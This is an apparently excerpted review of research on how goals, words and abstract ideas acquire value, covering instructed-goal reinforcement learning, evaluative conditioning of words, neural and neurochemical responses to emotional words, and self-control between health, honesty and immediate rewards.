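Value can spread through links, features and categories, but in the experiments so far it started from something the learner already liked or disliked. People can also treat an outcome as a success just because someone tells them it is one. If an experimenter says a purple swirl is the goal and a green swirl is not, people can use the swirls to learn which key to press, even though neither has ever come with food, money or praise.

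Repeated pairing with reward, which *Cultural Incentive Learning* calls conditioned reinforcement, can't explain this, because neither swirl has ever appeared with a reward. By that account, getting a swirl after a key press should produce no prediction error, so the person should learn nothing about the key.

The learning rule can stay the same if the goal determines what counts as reward:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α(r(o) − Q(a))

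Here o is the outcome, and the reward function r(o) is how much reward the learner gets from it. For food, r(o) depends largely on hunger. For an instructed goal, r(o) is 1 if the outcome is the goal picture and 0 otherwise, and it can change as soon as the instructions do. Suppose there are three keys, each with a starting value of 1/3, and α is 0.3. If pressing one key produces the goal picture, that key's value rises to 0.53 after one trial. To learn this way, the brain would have to set r(o) within seconds, and its reward circuits would have to respond to the result.

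### Reward signals for new pictures

In *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes*, McDougle, Ballard and colleagues (2021) scanned people's brains while they learned by trial and error which of two options was more likely to succeed. In one condition success earned points, and in the other it produced an abstract picture that the instructions had just labelled as the goal. The pictures changed on every trial, so none could gain value through repeated pairing.

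People learned from the goal pictures, though less well than from points, and both kinds of success produced reward-like signals in circuits that receive dopamine. In the picture condition, these signals were more reliable when the prefrontal cortex had been more active as people took in the goal. McDougle and colleagues suggest that the prefrontal cortex represents the goal and shapes how the reward circuits respond to it. The scans can't show that dopamine carried the signals or that the prefrontal activity caused them. In the dorsomedial striatum, the prediction error signal for goal pictures did not reach statistical significance.

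In *Human hacks and bugs in the recruitment of reward systems*, Molinaro and Collins (2023) investigated why people learn less well from goal pictures than from points. Students learned which of three keys went with each of six images. After each key press, they pressed another key to "collect" the outcome if it was a point or a goal picture. With new goal pictures on every trial, 90 students chose correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for points. They rarely made mistakes in collecting, so forgetting which picture was the goal can't explain much of the gap. Another 93 students, who had the same goal picture throughout, chose correctly 76% of the time, compared with 79% for points.

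Most of the drop in performance therefore seems to come from having to adopt a new goal each time. Some of it may come from weaker reward, since students in both groups said that getting a goal picture felt slightly less rewarding than getting a point. Students with a fixed goal picture had no preference between the goal and non-goal pictures before the task, but by the end they liked the goal picture more, rating it 0.65 points higher on a five-point scale. An instruction can evidently make a picture useful for learning right away, but people come to like it over many trials.

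### From a remembered goal to a simple rule

*Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2026) proposes that people first hold a goal in working memory, the small amount of information they can keep in mind at once, and compare each outcome with it. This works immediately for almost any goal, but leaves less working memory for learning what to do. If similar goals keep coming up, people can replace the pictures they were remembering as goals with a simple rule, such as "purple is good". Once this rule is in long-term memory, they can recognise success with little effort.

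Their first experiment tested whether having more goals makes learning harder. Fifty-four undergraduates learned which of three keys went with each of six images, seeing each image 12 times per block. Two blocks used points as feedback, and the other four used goal and non-goal pictures, with one, two, three or four pairs in a block.

Each trial began by showing the relevant pair with labels, so the students never needed to remember the others. Their accuracy still fell by roughly four percentage points with each additional pair, and even with one pair they were less accurate than with points. They were about equally good at collecting goal pictures in every block. The extra pairs therefore impaired learning about the keys without making success noticeably harder to recognise.

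Molinaro and Collins think the students were trying to keep all the goals in mind. But the pictures might also have interfered with one another in memory, so the second experiment kept the number of goals constant and varied how easily a rule could describe them. The outcomes were eight figures that differed in shape, colour and fill. In some blocks, one feature separated the four goals from the four non-goals; for example, every goal might be filled in. In others, all three features mattered. The goals might be a filled red square, a filled blue triangle, an empty blue square and an empty red triangle, and no weighted sum of the three features can separate these four from the rest.

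The 51 students in this experiment were about 8 percentage points more accurate when one feature was enough. They also made fewer mistakes when collecting goals in these blocks, but the difference in accuracy remained after the researchers accounted for those mistakes. Students collected goals faster when the same goals returned later in the experiment, taking 316 milliseconds on average instead of 422, and they sped up more when one feature was enough. Those with a larger difference in collecting speed between conditions tended to have a larger difference in accuracy.

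Two further experiments tested other explanations. Showing goal pictures more often did not improve learning when there were too many to keep in mind, so repetition alone was not enough. Learning was worse when the same picture was a goal on some trials and a non-goal on others. The earlier labels should not have mattered if people could follow each new instruction without difficulty.

These results are good evidence that people benefit from a simple description of success, but they show less clearly how people arrive at one. A learner that gradually attached value to individual features, without first holding a rule in working memory, would also find the one-feature blocks easier, because "filled in" would reliably accompany success.

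Molinaro and Collins also fitted reinforcement learning models to the students' choices. Giving each condition its own learning rate best captured the differences between conditions, which suggests that people with a difficult goal learn less from an outcome, not just that they choose more carelessly. A simpler model that adjusted the learning rate according to how quickly each student collected rewards fitted about as well in the first experiment and better in the second.

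The modelling doesn't show whether recognising success quickly improves learning or results from it. Quick recognition may free working memory for learning, or students who have already learned the right key may expect the goal picture and collect it sooner. The models also don't explain how people derive a rule from examples, how that rule enters long-term memory, or which brain regions are responsible. All the goals were simple and came from the experimenter, so the account still needs testing on goals that people set for themselves.

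People may not learn from such goals through reward prediction errors. Pan, Molinaro and Collins (2025), in *When 0 is good*, told 90 people that the goal was sometimes "+1" and sometimes "+0". With six images to learn, they were correct 75% of the time when aiming for +1 and 71% when aiming for +0. Working memory plus a habit-like process explained their choices better than working memory plus reinforcement learning. Habits that grow through repetition alone would explain why people tended to repeat their mistakes.

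On this explanation, people may use the goal outcome mainly as information. They remember that the key was right, without the key gaining value. Relying on memory in this way is harder in a task like McDougle and colleagues', where the better option sometimes fails and a single outcome is therefore a poor guide. The reward signals they found may matter more for learning in such tasks.

Simplifying a goal could also change what a person pursues. Suppose a woman wants to promote press freedom and decides to collect signatures for a petition. Counting signatures is much easier than judging whether the press has become freer, and she might keep feeling successful as the count rises even if the petition has no effect. Molinaro and Collins connect their account to the philosophical idea of value capture, in which a simple measure replaces the richer value it was meant to represent. They have not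 tested whether simplified reward rules cause this.

### Choosing the worst option

Goals can also affect brain activity that researchers have attributed to reward. In most experiments on choice, people pick the option they like best, so the most rewarding option is also the one that best fits their goal. In *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019) separated the two by sometimes asking people to pick the option they liked least.

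Participants first rated how much they would like to have various products. They then saw sets of four products and picked the best in one block and the worst in another. Suppose someone rated four products 8, 5, 5 and 2. Her best product is rated 4 points above the average of the other three, and her worst is rated 4 points below. A brain region that compares options by reward should respond in opposite ways to these two choices, but one that compares them by how well they fit the goal should respond similarly to both.

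Thirty people did the task in a scanner. Activity in the vmPFC and the lower striatum tracked how much better the chosen product fitted the goal than the others did. The researchers found no sign anywhere in the brain of a comparison by reward alone. When the products in a set were generally attractive, people were faster at picking the best one but slower at picking the worst. This difference in decision times held in a follow-up experiment in which participants received one of the products.

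Activity in the same regions still rose with how attractive the whole set was, whichever product people were looking for. When participants rated how much they liked each set, their ratings followed its reward value rather than its fit with the goal, so a person can find the bad product she is looking for without liking it.

This complicates the evidence that the vmPFC puts different goods on a common scale, because some of the activity in those experiments may have reflected how well an option fitted the instruction to choose the best. Goal fit may not be the whole explanation either, because an option that clearly fits the goal is also easy to choose, and Frömer and colleagues note that ease and confidence feel good in themselves. Their participants also had nothing to learn, so the experiment can't show that fitting a goal acts as a teaching signal.

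### Reaching a goal as a reward in itself

Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, propose that reaching a goal adds an intrinsic reward, one that the learner generates internally, to whatever the outcome is worth:

Total reward = ω × goal reached + (1 − ω) × external reward

"Goal reached" is 1 if the person did as well as the available options allowed and 0 otherwise, and ω is a weight between 0 and 1.

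This could explain an odd result from an earlier experiment in which 800 people learned about symbols in pairs. In one pair, the worse symbol gave 10 points a quarter of the time. In another, the better symbol gave 1 point three-quarters of the time. When people later chose between these two symbols, they picked the 10-point symbol only 42% of the time, although it gave 2.5 points on average and the other gave 0.75.

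The formula produces this result if, for example, 10 points count as 1, 1 point counts as 0.1, ω is 0.5, and any win counts as reaching the goal. A win of 10 points is worth 1 and a win of 1 point is worth 0.55. The first symbol's average value is 0.25 × 1, or 0.25, and the second's is 0.75 × 0.55, or about 0.41. The second symbol looks better because it more often gave people the feeling of having succeeded.

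A rival explanation, called range adaptation, is that people value each outcome relative to the best and worst outcomes available at the time. Both models reproduced the choices fairly well, but the goal model best described about a third of the participants, more than any other model. A new experiment designed to distinguish the two explanations also favoured the goal model, and so did a replication. These results support the idea that reaching goals affects learned preferences, though modelling choices can't show which brain signal is responsible.

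### Whether goals borrow their value

A sceptic could argue that participants value a purple swirl only as a sign that they are doing what the experimenter asked, because they already value pay, approval or doing well. On this view, the instruction links a new picture to an old reward, and people infer the picture's value from that link, much as rats infer the value of a preconditioned cue.

Pay is the least likely source of an arbitrary goal's value. Pan and colleagues paid their online participants by the hour, and Molinaro and Collins gave their students course credit for taking part, so reaching more goals did not earn anyone more money. Approval and the wish to do well are much harder to rule out. *Cultural Incentive Learning* counts social and cognitive motives among the things people find rewarding without learning to. If the wish to succeed is one of these motives, it could make any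 arbitrary goal rewarding.

Instructed goals may still be very different from ordinary secondary rewards, because almost any outcome could become rewarding once a person accepts it as a goal. Whether she ever wants the outcome for its own sake remains in dispute. *On the origin of the reward function* identifies two ways people come to treat a neutral outcome as an end in itself. They can learn that it goes with a reward, or they can see someone else pursue it and adopt the same aim. The paper treats verbal instruction as a possible third way.

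Researchers could test the role of approval by telling some participants, halfway through, that the computer has stopped recording and nobody will see their remaining answers. If the goal pictures get their value from approval, these participants should immediately learn less from them. Researchers could test the role of doing well by having the computer make some of the choices. If a goal picture still produced a reward signal after the computer's choice, it would be hard to attribute that signal to the participant's pride in getting the answer right.

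Researchers could also test whether people still work to see an old goal picture after it stops counting as a success. If its value depended entirely on the current goal, people should have no reason to keep working for it. The students who came to like their fixed goal picture might keep working to see it, but they rated it at the end of a session spent pursuing it, when they could easily have guessed which picture the researchers expected them to prefer.

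## What happens in the brain when a word or idea has valence

People who guess what a researcher hopes to find may say they like something when they don't. This has complicated research on how words acquire valence since the 1950s, when two psychologists tried to change how students felt about a nationality by pairing its name with pleasant or unpleasant words.

### Pleasant words and the name "Dutch"

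*Attitudes Established by Classical Conditioning* (Staats and Staats, 1958) tested whether a word can pass its valence to another word. Students believed they were learning two lists at once. Six nationalities appeared on a screen, 18 times each. About a second after each one appeared, the experimenter said a word and the students repeated it aloud. For half the students, "Dutch" always came with pleasant words such as "gift", "sacred" and "happy", and "Swedish" with unpleasant ones such as "bitter", "ugly" and "failure". The other half had the reverse. No spoken word went with the same name twice, so the words each student heard with "Dutch" had only their pleasantness or unpleasantness in common.

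The students then rated each name from 1 (pleasant) to 7 (unpleasant). The name paired with pleasant words averaged about 2.3, and the one paired with unpleasant words averaged about 3.0. When Staats and Staats repeated the experiment with "Tom" and "Bill", the averages were about 2.3 and 3.8. The analysis included 24 students in the first experiment and 48 in the second.

This resembles second-order conditioning, since "happy" already had value and the name came just before it. Staats and Staats thought ordinary sentences could work the same way, so that "Dutch people are honest" would pass some of the liking for "honest" to "Dutch". If they were right, thousands of sentences about freedom could lead a person to value it, even if nothing good happened to her. They acknowledged that their results concerned the names and did not show that the students would treat a Dutch person differently.

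In earlier work, Gregory Razran changed people's ratings of political slogans by showing them the slogans during a free lunch or alongside an unpleasant smell. A slogan is closer to an abstract idea than a first name is, and lunch is a primary reward. But the people given lunch may have changed their ratings partly to please their host.

### Students who guessed the purpose

Staats and Staats excluded 17 students who said they had noticed which names went with which kind of word. In *Social Psychology of a Classical Conditioning of Attitudes Experiment*, Page (1969) suspected that brief questioning misses many students who notice this. He repeated the procedure with 288 students and two nonsense syllables, "yof" and "wuh". Afterwards, he asked them 17 questions about what they had noticed, when they had noticed it, and how they thought the experimenter expected them to rate the syllables.

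Page scored each student from −6 to 6 by how much better they rated the syllable that had come with pleasant words. Students who had noticed the pairings and knew what ratings the experimenter expected averaged 4.6. Another 18 who had noticed the pairings without realising what he expected averaged 0.11, and students who had noticed neither averaged −0.02. The overall average was 1.37, which on its own would look like moderate conditioning.

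Automatic conditioning also can't easily explain why the effect was about twice as large near the end of the semester as at the beginning. Page had predicted this, because students who have studied psychology for months should be better at guessing what a psychologist wants. In an earlier study, one woman told him that she had marked the name "Bill" as bad for the sake of the experiment, although it was her husband's name.

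Page questioned the students after they had given their ratings, so his evidence about what they knew beforehand depends on their memory. A student who noticed that she now liked "yof" might have worked out why and then believed she had known all along. Still, if pairing alone had changed how people felt, the students who noticed nothing should have shown some effect. Page accepted that people may sometimes acquire attitudes through something like conditioning, but he didn't think this experiment could demonstrate it.

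### Association or belief

Psychologists have since studied evaluative conditioning with many other procedures. Hofmann, De Houwer and colleagues (2010), in *Evaluative conditioning in humans*, combined 214 studies and found a moderate average effect of 0.52 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.58). Pairing one thing with another can clearly change how much people say they like the first, but researchers still dispute how this happens.

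One explanation is that each pairing strengthens an association between the two things. After "Dutch" has been paired with "happy" enough times, it activates some of the same pleasantness, whatever the person believes about Dutch people. The other explanation is that people form a belief about how the two things are related and treat that belief as a reason to like or dislike one of them. These explanations make different predictions about a sentence like "censorship destroys freedom". The sentence puts "censorship" next to a word most people like, so a simple association should make censorship seem better, but the belief that it destroys freedom should make it seem worse.

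Hofmann and colleagues found larger effects when people were more aware of the pairings, and when the pleasant or unpleasant items were visible rather than subliminal. This supports the view that the effect depends on beliefs about the pairings, since people can hardly reason from a pairing they haven't noticed. But liking a symbol could also make people seem aware of its pairing. Someone who likes a symbol may guess, when asked, that it appeared with something pleasant, and she would seem aware if the guess was correct.

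*Implicit Attitude Formation Through Classical Conditioning* reports one of the main experiments supporting automatic association. Participants watched several hundred words and images in what they thought was a test of vigilance. Some of the items were unfamiliar and repeatedly appeared with something pleasant or unpleasant. In a surprise test, participants preferred the unfamiliar items that had appeared with pleasant things, both in their ratings and on an indirect measure.

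In 2021, Tal Moran and colleagues repeated this experiment with 1,478 people. They found a small effect when they used the original method to exclude participants who had noticed the pairings, but no effect with any of three other methods. The evidence that people can come to like something without noticing the pairings is therefore weak.

Being told about pairings can have a similar effect to experiencing them. Jan De Houwer reported in 2006 that telling people which unfamiliar things would go with pleasant or unpleasant words changed their preferences, even on a test based on reaction times. But this doesn't show that experienced pairings work through beliefs.

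A 2013 experiment by Moran and Yoav Bar-Anan suggests that both explanations could be partly right. People learned about families of imaginary creatures, some of which started or stopped a pleasant melody, while others started or stopped a horrible noise. When asked directly, people preferred creatures that stopped the noise to creatures that stopped the melody. On a reaction-time test, they favoured the creatures that had appeared with the melody, even those that had stopped it. Other experiments have found that reaction-time tests can also reflect how two things are related, so direct questions and reaction-time tests don't neatly separate belief from association.

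People's liking for an object can also change when they learn something new about the person or thing it was originally paired with. If they saw the object with a pleasant-looking stranger and later find out that he is a thief, they may like the object less. A cached value would not change in this way, so at least some evaluative conditioning must depend on a remembered link between the object and what it was paired with.

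### Emotion in the meaning of abstract words

Valence may be part of what an abstract word means. Stavroula Kousta and colleagues proposed in 2011 that people understand concrete words largely through what they have seen and done, and abstract words more through what they have felt. People usually recognise concrete words faster, but when the researchers compared words that were equally easy to picture and to imagine in a context, people recognised the abstract ones slightly faster. The abstract words tended to be more emotional, which accounted for their advantage.

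Three years later, Gabriella Vigliocco and colleagues reported an fMRI experiment with similarly matched words. Abstract words produced more activity than concrete ones in the front part of the anterior cingulate cortex, an area on the inner surface of the frontal lobe that is involved in emotion. For abstract words, activity there also depended on their valence.

If this is true of a word like "justice", learning what it means and learning to like it may be hard to separate. But the proposal cannot apply equally to all abstract words, because Winter traced the link between abstractness and valence to a small subset of them.

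Kaltwasser, Ries and colleagues (2013) provide a further test in *Independence of Valence and Reward in Emotional Word Processing*, because their abstract and concrete words were equally emotional. They used 300 nouns from the Affective Norms for English Words, a standard list of words rated for pleasantness. A third were positive, a third neutral and a third negative, and half of each group were abstract. Students pressed one button for abstract words and another for concrete words while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. The table shows the average time in milliseconds that 18 students took to answer correctly.

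| | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract words | 637 | 652 | 637 |
| Concrete words | 611 | 601 | 614 |

People were faster and made fewer mistakes with emotional abstract words than with neutral ones, but they were slower and made more mistakes with emotional concrete words. Valence also had a stronger effect on brain activity for abstract words than for concrete ones between 400 and 700 milliseconds after a word appeared.

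These results fit the idea that emotion helps people understand abstract words, but the task allows a simpler explanation. If people expect abstract words to be emotional, they could treat a feeling as a hint that the answer is "abstract". The hint would help with "justice" and mislead them with "coffin", which is the pattern in the table. The 2011 experiment avoids this problem because people only had to decide whether each string of letters was a word.

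People with the semantic variant of primary progressive aphasia gradually lose their knowledge of what words mean. *Valence as principal dimension of the semantic space in primary progressive aphasia* suggests that the front of the temporal lobe, which the disease damages, binds together the sensory features of concrete things, while more abstract features of meaning may depend on other regions. Someone with this disease might therefore forget what a wasp looks like but still know that "wasp" is unpleasant.

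### Scans of people reading emotional words

Some scanning experiments have found that positive words engage regions involved in reward. *On Elementary Affective Decisions* (Jacobs, Hofmann and Kinder, 2016) describes one in which people only had to decide whether strings of letters were real words. Positive words still produced more activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, so the response did not depend on people deliberately judging whether they liked the word. In *Emotional Picture and Word Processing*, positive words and phrases were associated with activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, the thalamus (a relay structure deep in the brain) and the tail of the caudate, in the striatum.

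Other experiments have not found this pattern. *Emotional valence and arousal affect reading in an interactive way* reports no overall effect of valence. Activity in the insula depended on how valence combined with arousal (how exciting or calming a word is). It was higher for exciting positive words and calming negative ones than for calming positive words and exciting negative ones. In *Neural correlates of emotional valence for faces and words*, only the early visual cortex distinguished positive from negative in both faces and words.

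Brain scans may detect whether a word is emotional more easily than whether it is good or bad. *Unaware processing of words activates experience-derived information in conceptual-semantic brain networks* measured brain activity while people processed words without being aware of them. In small parts of the amygdala, orbitofrontal cortex and anterior cingulate cortex, emotional words produced more activity than names of objects people can handle, but there was no specific effect of valence. The amygdala contains some neurons that respond to positive things and others that respond to negative things, so a scan that averages over many of them could miss the difference.

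### Dopamine, serotonin and norepinephrine

Measuring chemical release while people read valued words is a more direct way to study how the brain responds to them. In *Emotional words evoke region- and valence-specific patterns of concurrent neuromodulator release*, Batten, Hartle and colleagues (2025) tracked rapid changes in dopamine, serotonin and norepinephrine, a chemical that affects alertness, as patients judged positive, negative and neutral words. They measured all three chemicals in the thalamus of 13 patients and the anterior cingulate cortex of 6. The words came from the same list that Kaltwasser's team used, according to Pastor's Virginia Tech press release, *Dopamine and Serotonin Drive Emotional Word Processing*.

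Words with valence changed the release of these chemicals in both regions. The pattern depended on the region and on whether the word was positive or negative, and no chemical signaled only one valence. In the anterior cingulate cortex, the dopamine response also differed between the left and right sides, but with only six patients, this difference could easily be due to chance.

Suppose the positive words in such an experiment have a value of 0.5, neutral words 0 and negative words −0.5, and all three kinds are equally common and come in random order. The expected value before each word is then 0. If γ is 1, the prediction error when a word appears is the value of the word, so on the standard account of dopamine, dopamine should rise for "love" and fall for "murder". If serotonin moves in the opposite direction, as it did in the mouse experiments on reward, it should fall for "love" and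 rise for "murder".

Batten and colleagues' results do not fit a rule this simple. They aren't strong evidence against the standard account, because dopamine follows prediction errors most clearly in the lower striatum, where the team did not record. But they do show that nobody can infer a word's valence from the level of one chemical. Positive and negative words are also more arousing than neutral ones, so they could change chemical release by making people more alert.

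Language can involve these chemicals for reasons unrelated to valence. *Neuropharmacology of language* describes an experiment in which the brain responded more strongly to sentences with ambiguous grammar after a drug raised dopamine and norepinephrine levels. The paper's explanation is that these chemicals adjust how much effort people put into understanding a sentence. Some of the release that Batten's team recorded might likewise reflect the effort of judging a word.

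Despite these uncertainties, this is the best evidence that words engage the chemical systems involved in reward learning, because it does not depend on blood flow. Researchers could test whether the dopamine response is a prediction error by giving patients a signal before each word that predicts what kind of word is coming. If the response is a prediction error, it should move from the word to the signal, as it moves from juice to a light in monkeys that have learned that the light predicts juice.

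### Wanting food and wanting other things

If abstract values develop from primary rewards, the brain might respond similarly when people want food and when they want something unrelated to any bodily need. Chen and Wang (2026), in *Exploring partially shared valuation-related neural responses between abstract desirability and food incentive*, looked for this overlap in ten people.

In one fMRI session, participants saw pictures of objects, events and people, and pressed a button to show whether they wanted to own the object, take part in the event or become the person. Chen and Wang call this "abstract desirability" because it applies across different kinds of things, but the pictures did not show abstract concepts. In two other sessions, the same people judged how much they wanted various foods, once after fasting for about 18 hours and once after a buffet meal. They wanted 58% of the foods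 more when hungry.

In Chen and Wang's first maps of brain activity, desirable objects, events, people and food all seemed to produce more activity than undesirable ones in medial frontal areas and the anterior cingulate cortex. But these maps used lenient statistical thresholds. With a threshold of p < 0.01 and 50,000 points in the brain, about 500 points would pass by chance even if there were no real difference in activity. Counting only clusters of at least 20 points removes many of these false positives, but it doesn't guarantee that the remaining clusters are real.

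In the stricter tests, no area responded reliably to desirable things of all three kinds, and the maps for food and for other desirable things did not overlap. Tests limited to three regions known to track value also showed nothing in common. Chen and Wang describe their results as preliminary support for partly shared processes, but the stricter tests do not justify that claim.

The experiment had ten participants and could easily have missed a real overlap, so it is also poor evidence that food and other desires are separate in the brain. Oscar Bartra's combined analysis is much better evidence that money and food affect the same regions. But money is an ordinary reward that people can spend on food, and nobody has shown a similar overlap between food and an idea such as honesty.

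### Expecting money while reading words

Kaltwasser and colleagues mainly tested whether expecting money changes how the brain responds to a word's valence. The students saw one of three cues one second before each word. The cue "+5" meant that a correct answer would win five cents, "−5" meant that a wrong answer would lose five cents, and "0" meant that no money was at stake. Each of the 300 words appeared once with each cue.

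The chance to win money changed the brain's response during the first 300 milliseconds after a word appeared, whereas the word's valence changed it between 400 and 700 milliseconds. The two effects also had different distributions across the scalp. The effect of valence on the brain's response did not depend at any point on how much money was at stake, and neither did its effect on the students' speed and accuracy.

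Kaltwasser and colleagues conclude that word valence and expected reward have independent mechanisms. They argue that their experiment was sensitive enough to detect an interaction between money and valence because it detected the separate effect of each. But detecting an interaction usually takes more participants than detecting either effect alone, and they had only 18. Scalp electrodes also record mostly from the cortex, so they could have missed a shared process in the striatum or midbrain.

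The late response was about equally strong for positive words, such as "love", and negative words, such as "murder", so it seems to reflect how emotional a word is rather than whether it is good or bad. That makes it a poor place to look for a connection with winning and losing money.

The design also paired every word equally often with the chance of a gain, the risk of a loss and nothing at stake, so no word predicted money. According to the prediction error rule, the students should therefore have learned nothing about the value of the words. The results show that a brief prospect of five cents does not change the response to a word that already has valence, but they provide little evidence about whether past rewards helped to create that valence.

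### Where the valence came from

The same limit applies to the chemical recordings and the scans of people reading. Batten and colleagues showed that words with valence change the release of chemicals involved in reward learning, and some of the scans show activity in regions that track value. But the participants had known the words for years, so these results don't show that reward systems gave the words their valence. Someone taught at school that tyranny is bad might respond to the word as strongly as someone who had lived under a tyrant.

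Jacobs and colleagues propose that a word's valence comes partly from experience of what it refers to and partly from the other words it appears with. In one database, the words that children aged 8 to 12 liked most included "gift" and "friend", and the words they liked least included "murder" and "deception". Most of the children had presumably received gifts, but few can have witnessed a murder, so they must have learned much of their feeling about the word "murder" from stories and conversation.

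An experiment by Annekathrin Schacht and colleagues, which Kaltwasser and colleagues describe, comes closer to showing the effect of reward. Participants learned to associate unfamiliar Chinese words with winning money, losing money or neither. When they later had to pick out these words from new ones, the words linked to winning produced a stronger brain response at about 150 milliseconds and again between 550 and 700 milliseconds. The later response came at about the same time as the response to familiar emotional words in Kaltwasser's experiment, although the participants did not know what the Chinese words meant.

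In this experiment, learning about money changed how the brain responded to a word. But scalp recordings can't show whether dopamine caused the change, and a stronger response to a word doesn't establish that the participants liked it. The words also had no meaning for the participants, so any value the words gained was attached to their written form rather than to an idea.

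## How valued ideas compete with immediate rewards

Acting honestly can require a person to give up money, whereas rating the word "honesty" as pleasant does not. Suppose a shop refunds a man twice by mistake, and he can keep the extra money if he says nothing. He likes the idea of honesty, but he would also like the money.

Honesty could be one more feature of each option, with its own weight. Suppose keeping the money scores 4 for gain and −5 for honesty relative to returning it, and the weights are 1 for gain and 0.5 for honesty. The weighted total is 4 − 2.5 = 1.5, so keeping the money has the higher value.

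The weights could also depend on what he is paying attention to. If a form asks him to confirm how much the shop owes him, he may think of honesty, and its weight may briefly rise to 0.9. The total is then 4 − 4.5, or −0.5, so he returns the money, even though he values honesty no more than before.

Alternatively, he may follow a rule such as "don't keep what isn't yours" without comparing the options. Raising the amount should help to distinguish the two possibilities. If he is weighing money against honesty, a large enough refund will tempt him, whereas the amount is irrelevant to the rule. But a man who gives honesty enormous weight would also return any refund a shop is likely to make, so his behaviour may look the same in both cases.

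### Dieters choosing between health and taste

*Self-Control in Decision-Making Involves Modulation of the vmPFC Valuation System* (Hare, Camerer and Rangel, 2009) reports the best-known experiment on this kind of conflict. The researchers scanned dieters who first rated 50 foods separately for taste and health. Each dieter then chose between a reference food, which they had rated neutral on both, and each of the other foods. The researchers honored one choice, picked at random.

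The researchers sorted people by what they chose. The 19 "self-controllers" took both health and taste into account and turned down most foods they found tasty but unhealthy. The 18 "non-self-controllers" chose by taste alone. In both groups, activity in the vmPFC, which tracks the value of many kinds of goods, rose with how much people wanted the food. This activity reflected both health and taste in the self-controllers, but only taste in the others. This fits the idea that health adds to a food's value and doesn't need a separate system to overrule taste.

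Part of the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (dlPFC), on the side of the frontal lobe, was more active when people resisted temptation than when they gave in. Its activity did not track the health ratings, so it did not seem to be computing a rival value. Hare and colleagues proposed that the dlPFC makes health count for more in the vmPFC. They found only an indirect link between activity in the two regions, through another part of the frontal lobe.

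The difference between the groups is less informative than it looks because the researchers defined the groups by how much health affected their choices. Any brain region that tracks people's choices should reflect health more in the group whose choices depended more on it.

In *Can we have a second helping?*, Scholz, Chan and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with 80 people in the Netherlands. Only six met the original definition of a self-controller, so the team relaxed it, as planned in advance, which gave groups of 15 and 65. The vmPFC again tracked how much people wanted the food. It reliably reflected how healthy the food was only in the self-controllers, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.093). The original paper had not reported that comparison.

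The finding about the dlPFC did not hold up. The original analysis used the point in the region that responded most strongly in each person. Using a similar method, Scholz and colleagues also found more activity when people resisted temptation. But they found the same effect in white matter, which consists mostly of nerve fibres and should not respond differently to success and failure. The effect disappeared when they averaged over the whole dlPFC region. They found mixed evidence that the dlPFC influences the vmPFC, and only when they included everyone who had resisted temptation at least once.

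### Self-control or a close decision

When the dlPFC is more active during a healthy or generous choice, the activity may reflect how hard the options are to tell apart rather than an effort to hold back a desire. Hutcherson, Tusche and Kable (2022) argue for this explanation in *Evidence accumulation, not 'self-control', explains dorsolateral prefrontal activation during normative choice*. In their model, the brain adds up noisy evidence for each option until the total reaches a threshold. When two options have similar values, this takes longer and involves more activity.

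Suppose a woman gives taste a weight of 1 and health a weight of 0.5, and an apple is 5 points healthier than either of two desserts. A cake that is 4 points tastier than the apple beats it by 1.5, but a biscuit that is only 2 points tastier loses to it by 0.5. She chooses the apple only over the biscuit, where the difference in value is smaller, so her healthy choice takes longer and produces more dlPFC activity. If she swaps the weights, the apple beats the cake by 3 and the biscuit by 4, so choosing it becomes easy. The model therefore predicts that people who concentrate on health should need less dlPFC activity to choose healthily, whereas they should need more if the region worked by restraining desire.

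Hutcherson and colleagues tested this with existing brain scans. In one experiment, 49 people chose how to divide money with an anonymous partner. When they chose naturally, the dlPFC was more active for generous choices than for selfish ones. That difference disappeared when the researchers told them to focus on ethics or on their partner's feelings. Scans of more than 100 people choosing food gave a similar result when people focused on health, although the effect of focusing on health did not differ significantly from that of focusing on taste.

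The food experiment also supports the idea that attention changes the weights. When people focused on health, its estimated weight in their choices rose about eightfold, and the weight of taste fell by more than half, though some participants may have been trying to do what the experimenter wanted. Subtler prompts have had less consistent effects. *From attributes to value*, a 2025 study with colour-coded food labels, found that red labels raised vmPFC activity when people decided how much to pay, but green and yellow ones did not.

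Brain stimulation studies have not established what the dlPFC does. Hutcherson and colleagues note that disrupting it made people less patient in one experiment but more generous in another.

People can also resist an immediate reward without relying much on the dlPFC. *Neural Correlates of Emotion Regulation in the Ventral Prefrontal Cortex* (Viviani, 2014) describes an experiment by Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher in which people chose between a small sum now and a larger one later. Activity in the vmPFC and related regions tracked the value of waiting, and choosing to wait did not recruit the regions associated with effortful control.

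Viviani found something similar with ideas. People made sentences from scrambled words such as "is bleak the future bright", which allow either an optimistic or a pessimistic sentence. Healthy people make the pessimistic one only 20 to 30% of the time. When they chose freely, the vmPFC was more active and the upper prefrontal regions were less active. The upper regions became active when the experimenter told people to avoid negative sentences. Someone who prefers an optimistic thought may therefore not need to suppress the pessimistic one.

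### Approval and giving

An honest or generous act can bring its own rewards, including other people's approval. In 2008, Keise Izuma and colleagues scanned 19 people during two tasks. In one, they won money. In the other, they read flattering descriptions of themselves that they believed strangers had chosen. The money and the praise activated overlapping parts of the striatum.

Approval can't fully explain the pleasure of giving. In 2007, William Harbaugh and colleagues gave 19 women $100 each and scanned their brains as some of the money went to a food bank. Some transfers were compulsory, like a tax, and others were voluntary. Even compulsory transfers increased activity in reward regions, although the women could take little credit for them. Women whose brains responded more strongly to the food bank's gains also gave more when they had a choice. Voluntary transfers produced a larger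 response than compulsory ones, which could reflect satisfaction at having decided to give.

These results suggest that a good deed can compete with money partly because it is rewarding, though often at a disadvantage. In another experiment that Hutcherson and colleagues analysed, 51 people divided money with an anonymous partner and, on average, gave their own payment more than twice the weight of their partner's.

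### Actions that feel wrong even when they are harmless

The man with the refund might feel uneasy about keeping it even if he were certain that nobody would lose anything. To explain such reactions, the psychologist Fiery Cushman proposed in *Action, Outcome, and Value* (2013) that moral judgement combines values stored for actions, as in model-free learning, with values computed from expected outcomes, as in model-based learning.

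Cushman used this to explain why most people think it acceptable to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but wrong to push a man off a footbridge to stop it. One person dies instead of five in both cases, but pushing people has usually led to distress and punishment, so it has a negative stored value, whereas flipping a switch has no such history.
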